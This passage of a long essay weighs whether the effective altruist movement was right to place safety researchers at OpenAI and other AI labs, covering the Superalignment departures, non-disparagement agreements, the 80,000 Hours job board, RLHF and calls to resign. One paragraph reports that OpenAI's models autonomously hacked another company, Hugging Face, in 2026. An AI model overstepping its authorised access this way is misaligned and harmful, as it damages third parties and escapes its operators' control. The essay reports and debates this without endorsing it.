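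The chatbot lists are a crude measure, but the reader's objection also applies to Kokotajlo's figures. Losing nearly half of a group within months is a lot, but nobody has published turnover figures for OpenAI's other research groups over the same period. The reasons Leike and Kokotajlo gave for leaving are better evidence of a problem with safety than the number of people who left.

### What former employees could say

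For years the public heard little from people who had left OpenAI. Since at least 2017 the company had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements whose existence they could not disclose. After OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it also gave many employees a financial stake, often worth millions of dollars, that they could lose by refusing to sign. Kokotajlo refused and gave up a stake that he said was 85% of his family's wealth. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from the following weeks, more than 500 people may have signed.

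The agreements biased the record in OpenAI's favor. Former employees could say the company was careful but not that it was reckless, and outsiders couldn't tell whether those who said nothing were content or bound by an agreement. Anyone who judged the inside strategy before May 2024 by how few former employees complained would therefore have been too optimistic. Fear of losing money also explains why several of Kahn's sources would speak only anonymously.

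Karnofsky has confirmed that he did not sign one of these agreements. When asked about them in 2022, he said he did not know whether OpenAI used them. A safety-minded director needed to know about a contract that stopped staff from criticising the company.

However, the effect of the agreements is easy to exaggerate. One signer, who later worked at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected any decision. In this person's experience, other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything an employee learns at work; the risk that a company might be less willing to collaborate with a critic or might make life harder for the critic's colleagues; and many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. All of these continued after OpenAI changed its exit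 papers.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' stakes and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, another LessWrong post, suspected that OpenAI had left out prominent safety researchers, who would be unable to say so. Piper later wrote that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone, apart from people with mutual agreements. One former employee who received a release initially stayed silent about it, because the message lifted the ban on criticism but not on mentioning the agreement.

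### Evaporative cooling

When a liquid evaporates, its fastest molecules escape first and the rest becomes cooler. Evaporative cooling in a group is similar, in that the most worried members leave first, so those who remain are less worried on average. For example, five researchers might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, an average of 23%. If the most worried one resigns, the average falls to about 16%, and if the next one follows, to about 12%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the most worried researcher left is the one who says 20%, which was below the original average.

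The people who stay may also change their minds. Kokotajlo warned those still at OpenAI about groupthink. He said the majority in a company decides what counts as a reasonable view, and employees have incentives to conclude that their own company should win the race to AGI. Each departure can also make the next more likely, because it leaves the remaining worried researchers with fewer allies.

Evaporative cooling fits what happened in 2024, but it can't explain why the first people left. Leike blamed a disagreement over priorities, and Kokotajlo had started thinking about leaving before the board crisis, which he said "sealed the deal". No one has published a survey of how worried OpenAI's staff were before and after the departures. Kokotajlo said he still had friends working on AGI safety there, and that some former members of the team could continue similar projects in other groups. Evaporative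 cooling probably made the losses worse, but how much worse is unknown.

### In defence of the team

The team produced research in its ten months. In December 2023 it published experiments on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a less capable model supervised a more capable one. The setup stood in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. Leike was also proud of his researchers' earlier work helping to train language models on human feedback and using AI to study what happens inside other models. The weak-to-strong paper had twelve authors. Four had left by mid-May, and the lead author, Collin Burns, had left by late August.

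Some critics thought the project had been "safety-washing", meaning safety work done for publicity. In the comments on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a LessWrong commenter answered that a company interested only in publicity would have spent the money on lobbying and marketing. The commenter argued that few politicians had heard of Superalignment, and that OpenAI had also published good policy research that hardly anyone would read. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI contained rival factions, and that one had wanted the team because it cared about safety, while Altman's had agreed to it, perhaps for the publicity. One critic replied that this made little difference if Altman's side could drive the other out whenever it liked.

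The idea of rival factions explains the research better, but the critic's reply explains the team's lack of compute. A company can sincerely support safety work that requires few sacrifices, so the best test of leverage is what happens when the work competes with the company's other priorities. Superalignment competed with OpenAI's products and other research for chips, and it usually lost. A different result in November 2023 might have left Sutskever able to get the team its compute, so this record doesn't prove that the team was bound to lose.

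Leaving also achieved something. The same critic welcomed the resignations because they showed the public how little power the safety staff had. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and Piper's reporting got OpenAI to drop agreements it had used for years. Employees soon wrote letters, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses one in which they asked for a way to act when a lab endangers safety. Such warnings carry more weight from people who have worked inside the company and given up a good job. Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI. He thought he had probably done some good there and wished only that he had left sooner.

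### Did this test an effective altruist strategy?

OpenAI created the Superalignment team two years after Karnofsky left the board, and put Sutskever, one of its founders, in charge. No effective altruist funder paid for the team or chose its leaders. Sutskever's interest in the problem could easily have led to a similar team without the movement, so the team's collapse does not show that an Open Philanthropy plan failed.

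Part of the case for working inside a leading lab was that safety researchers would have access to its computers and newest models. Superalignment's experience tests that assumption. The chief scientist led the team and OpenAI had publicly promised it compute, so it had about as good a chance of getting that access as any safety team could expect, but it still had trouble getting chips. Junior researchers who joined because they worried about AI would presumably have had less influence.

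The movement's supporters also can't cite this case only when it helps them. If the 2023 pledge showed that the grant had worked, as the EA Forum commenter thought, then OpenAI's failure to keep the pledge counts against the grant. It is more consistent to give the movement little credit for the pledge and little blame for the failure to keep it.

### OpenAI's record since 2024

OpenAI has continued to lose safety staff and reorganise its teams. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team. In July its models autonomously hacked another company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who thought the models might have reached a level of danger covered by OpenAI's own risk policies. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called its culture "broken". OpenAI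 replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The company has kept publishing safety research, and in August 2026 it announced new security measures and said it had paused training for two weeks after the hack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI* page.

None of this shows what the earlier safety staff achieved, because nobody can observe an OpenAI that never employed them. The pause in training might owe something to habits that Leike's team left behind, but OpenAI had plenty of reason to pause anyway, because its models had just hacked another firm. The hack might not have happened if Leike and his colleagues had stayed, or it might have been worse without their earlier work. OpenAI's internal records of which compute requests it granted, and which releases it delayed because safety staff objected,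 would be much better evidence of their influence.

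## Whether to keep sending people to OpenAI

Recruitment depended on a steady supply of safety-minded people willing to work at OpenAI. After the resignations of May 2024, forum writers disagreed about whether the inside strategy had been worth trying. In the comments on Stephen Fowler's post about the grant, one reader said the strategy had failed predictably and eroded trust in the community's leaders. Another thought having tried it still "looks pretty good". Someone could agree with the second reader and still think it was time to stop. 80,000 Hours had to decide whether to stop, because it was advertising OpenAI's vacancies.

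### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours runs a job board with the tagline "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". It lists some jobs because the work might do a lot of good, and others because they build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that could be useful later. As late as February 2024, one of its writers, Benjamin Hilton, said that even a non-safety job at a leading lab could be the best step for some readers.

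In July 2024 a forum user called Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs at OpenAI altogether. Raemon cited the broken promise of computing power, the non-disparagement agreements and Altman's treatment of the board. Several former employees had also said, some of them privately, that OpenAI's safety culture was not on track to handle AGI. Raemon accepted that a few people with good judgment and a clear plan might do useful work there, but argued that a job board cannot select for them. Because OpenAI could announce another safety team and then do the minimum, Raemon thought it could regain trust only through steps that required real sacrifice, such as Altman's departure.

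Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing an AI catastrophe. But he said listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. After the news that spring, the board had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. He argued that even a reckless company wants to keep its models from competitors, and that the world is better off if those models don't leak. He thought safety researchers could also do important work there, even if they had little power and the company put capabilities first.

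Raemon did not press the point about security jobs, but asked how Barnes would notice if OpenAI called ordinary product research "alignment". Raemon thought one advertised alignment job was 60% likely to be mainly capabilities work. Barnes relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he did not expect to be straightforward lies. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal became less focused on safety.

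The publication test is too easy to pass. The Superalignment team would have passed it while executives were refusing its requests for chips. Better tests would be whether a team gets the resources it needs and whether its objections ever delay a product, but outsiders rarely find out.

80,000 Hours rewrote its disclaimers during the discussion, and Barnes said it was considering how to avoid implying endorsement. The complaint predated the OpenAI dispute and has continued after it. One critic considered the job board's presentation mostly fixed in September 2023 but wrote in August 2026 that it was misleading again.

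### What a listing implies

In an earlier Twitter poll by that critic, 55% of 140 respondents said they had not known that the job board listed some jobs mainly for career capital, and that they considered this important. The respondents chose to take part, and the poll did not ask about OpenAI. Still, it suggests that many readers treated a listing as a recommendation despite the small print.

One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to separate the employers it was happy to endorse from a wider list of useful jobs, preferably under another name. Another compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its job if it cannot publish a bad rating. The second commenter recalled that many people had taken seriously what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed.

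One commenter asked whether anyone who would do good work at OpenAI would apply only because 80,000 Hours listed its jobs. OpenAI is so well known that anyone who first heard of it from a job board would be unlikely to contribute much to safety there. The listing was more likely to sway people who already knew the company and were unsure about applying, but trusted 80,000 Hours.

This objection is slightly overstated, since someone can know about OpenAI without knowing that it has a security vacancy. But it correctly separates the value of a hire from the value of an advertisement. A good security engineer might do a lot for OpenAI, but the advertisement contributes to that only if the engineer would not have applied without it. Meanwhile, every visitor sees OpenAI on a list of jobs that are supposed to help the world.

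### Would someone else take the job?

Defenders of working at OpenAI often argue that if a safety-minded person declines a job, the company will hire somebody less careful. On this view, an employee is responsible only for the difference between their own work and their replacement's. That can make even a capabilities job look harmless, because the work would have happened anyway.

The argument can be right for each person and wrong for the group. Suppose four researchers are qualified for a job, and each would accept it with a probability of 90%. If one declines, the chance that at least one of the other three accepts is

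1 − 0.1³ = 0.999.

Each researcher can truthfully say that declining the job would make almost no difference. But if all four care about AI risk and all four decline, the job stays unfilled.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, says in *What just happened?* (2026) that researchers who cared about alignment helped build ChatGPT and the similar systems at DeepMind and Anthropic. He says the "someone else" who would have done the work anyway was therefore often another person making the same excuse. He recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves.

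But many AI researchers do not share these worries and would have carried on. Ngo himself thinks large language models would have arrived without OpenAI. One of his readers estimated that the safety community had brought AI forward by two to four years at most. If so, a collective refusal could have delayed the technology but would not have prevented it.

Ngo's rule can also support the opposite conclusion. Another reader pointed out that if everyone who feared AI stayed away from the labs, only people without that fear would build it. So someone choosing for the whole group still has to judge whether a slower race among less worried people would be safer.

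### How safety research fed into ChatGPT

The most serious objection to sending people to OpenAI is that those who went made AI more powerful while believing they were making it safer. Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers use those predictions to score the first model's answers during training.

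Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, worked on the method. Ngo writes that they began with agents doing simple tasks in toy environments and moved on to language models, which led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that followed instructions better. Christiano and others had hoped to then develop ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Ngo says this mostly didn't happen, and that an engineer who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work.

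His second example is WebGPT, a 2021 project that let OpenAI's models browse the internet. John Schulman, who was working on it, told Ngo it would help with safety because models that can look things up will be more honest. That argument persuaded several researchers who had come to OpenAI to work on alignment. ChatGPT then reused much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release drew many billions of dollars into AI.

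One researcher who was at OpenAI at the time recalled telling colleagues that the argument about honesty used to justify the project was obviously not a good one, but the project went ahead.

This history is a problem for the job board's compromise. Barnes kept safety jobs and dropped the rest, but in 2021 WebGPT might well have looked like a safety project. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and replied to Ngo at length, thinks safety research and commercial work unavoidably overlap. He argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures to do what people want, so any progress on alignment makes the products easier to sell. Marks therefore doesn't think a commercial benefit is enough to condemn the research, and would judge it by whether it made AI safer by more than it sped AI up.

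### Christiano's defence

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF, in part by arguing that the method mattered less to ChatGPT than critics suppose, because OpenAI could have got a very similar effect by training the model on examples of good conversations. Ngo responds by citing OpenAI's own results, in which raters preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a model with 175 billion that, by Ngo's account, OpenAI had trained on examples.

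That comparison may overstate RLHF's advantage. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the raters. Ngo at first said this did not change his point much, then conceded that it could greatly reduce the advantage. The results therefore cannot show that ChatGPT needed RLHF, but Ngo's complaint that Christiano should have discussed them is fair.

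Christiano also argued that holding back would create an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that companies would later make all at once. If nobody used RLHF, people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be slower now but more abrupt later. He thought it much better for a transformative model to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company already spending heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

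Suppose, for illustration, that early work on RLHF brings dangerous AI forward from 2032 to 2030, but stretches the last stage before it, when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, from six months to twelve. Researchers gain six months in that last stage and lose two and a half years of ordinary preparation. The trade is worthwhile only if a month in the last stage is worth more than five ordinary months. Christiano's argument depends on estimates like these, and nobody has reliable ones.

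Ngo says the argument can excuse speeding up almost anything if one assumes that something else will limit progress later. He adds that many safety researchers now expect AI to improve itself through better software alone, in which case a chip shortage would not limit it. One reader replied that even software-driven acceleration would be slower if it began when there were fewer chips. Marks found most of Christiano's case solid in retrospect, including the view that researchers had to try RLHF before anything more complicated, but thought the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked.

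### Was there a better route?

Another reply to Ngo is that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, a group could have worked sensibly on both and still mostly advanced capabilities. The reader who made this point was not sure that any feasible strategy would have produced a much better ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress.

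Fowler thought the obvious alternative, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), could have used the 2017 grant better. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected that MIRI had also planned to have a small team build a self-improving AI, so more money in 2016 would have supported that plan. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan by then. Dai pointed to its statements from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him. Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan would have failed less badly, because its first step was to understand how intelligent agents work in theory, which required little computing power.

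These replies weaken the claim that the movement missed an obviously better option, but they do not answer Ngo's main charge, which is that people who achieve the opposite of their stated aims, and find reasons to carry on, should not have great power. He makes this charge even though he says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. One reader objected that the size of the harm still matters, because many of these researchers had openly accepted some acceleration in exchange for other benefits. That is a good defense of anyone who stated the tradeoff beforehand, but not of the researchers who said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities and changed the justification later.

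### Employees as critics

Critics of recruitment also worry that employees absorb their employer's outlook. Ngo offers himself as an example. He joined OpenAI largely for the money, prestige and closeness to power. He once downvoted a forum post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He also believed Altman's claim that faster progress would prevent an overhang of computing power, until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

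One man's account of his own motives cannot show how common this is, and the researcher who objected to WebGPT's rationale is a counterexample. But dependence on an employer can discourage criticism even when it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. A former DeepMind communications staffer recalled that the company used to steer researchers away from questions about existential risk and towards subjects like health and climate. Relaxing that policy took months of internal lobbying.

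Christiano's career shows both the drawbacks and the possible benefits of staying close to a company. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and Ngo could find no instance of him publicly criticizing the company in those years. When he left, he signed the standard non-disparagement agreement, which he did not discuss publicly until 2026. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the safety committee that can halt model releases. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

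When he joined as a director, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. So a director can still say alarming things in public, although commenters noted that he had softened his tone because of the role. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

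Ngo was disappointed by the appointment and gave up his membership of Constellation, an AI safety organisation where he considered Christiano the biggest influence on strategy. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up some of their freedom to speak publicly in order to influence powerful institutions, while others remain independent. This requires enough respected people to stay outside, which is harder when a career path sends the most talented researchers to the companies.

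### Anthropic and the call to leave

The same argument applies to Anthropic, which employs many people who worry about AI risk. Ngo fears that the safety community trusts Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI. He points out that Dario Amodei led OpenAI's effort to scale up GPT-3, and so helped start the race that Anthropic cites as a reason for building powerful models.

One reader replied that the world has gained a leading company that takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, does good alignment research and would probably support a pause. Ngo answered that a company convinced of its own altruism can always decide that falling behind would be bad for the world. He did credit Anthropic with not releasing its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT. Another reader suggested that without this restraint, Anthropic might have had the public audience and political influence that OpenAI has now.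 If a company works at the frontier to gain influence, restraint that reduces its influence also weakens its reason for being there.

Marks has a better view of Anthropic than most of its critics, and he too thinks that placing safety-minded people in labs to gain political leverage is now a weak plan. He expects employees to lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. He says Anthropic already has many capabilities staff who care about safety, so one more would add little. He finds its leaders reasonable and responsive to good arguments, but warns that if they have fooled him, they would probably fool a newcomer too. He recommends that most people work at independent research groups, at government institutes or on a company's safety team rather than help a favourite lab move faster.

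Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in October 2026 and urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. LessWrong users had been discussing the less drastic option of staying and refusing harmful work until fired. One doubted that a company would make a martyr of an employee it could sideline. Another thought that current employees make effective protesters but that a loud resignation is more effective still, and cited Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction.

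Resignations have this effect only because the people resigning once took the job. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, argued that Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings got attention partly because he had worked at OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted and refused to join, he might have remained unknown. Kulveit's own group chose not to pursue several ideas for making language models more capable, and then struggled to keep staff and raise money.

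Recruiting people in the hope that they will later resign in protest would be risky. Ngo thinks that almost all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people who did not share their aims. He says that neither of them had planned this, and that most of the alignment researchers he knew there got worse at dealing with such people.
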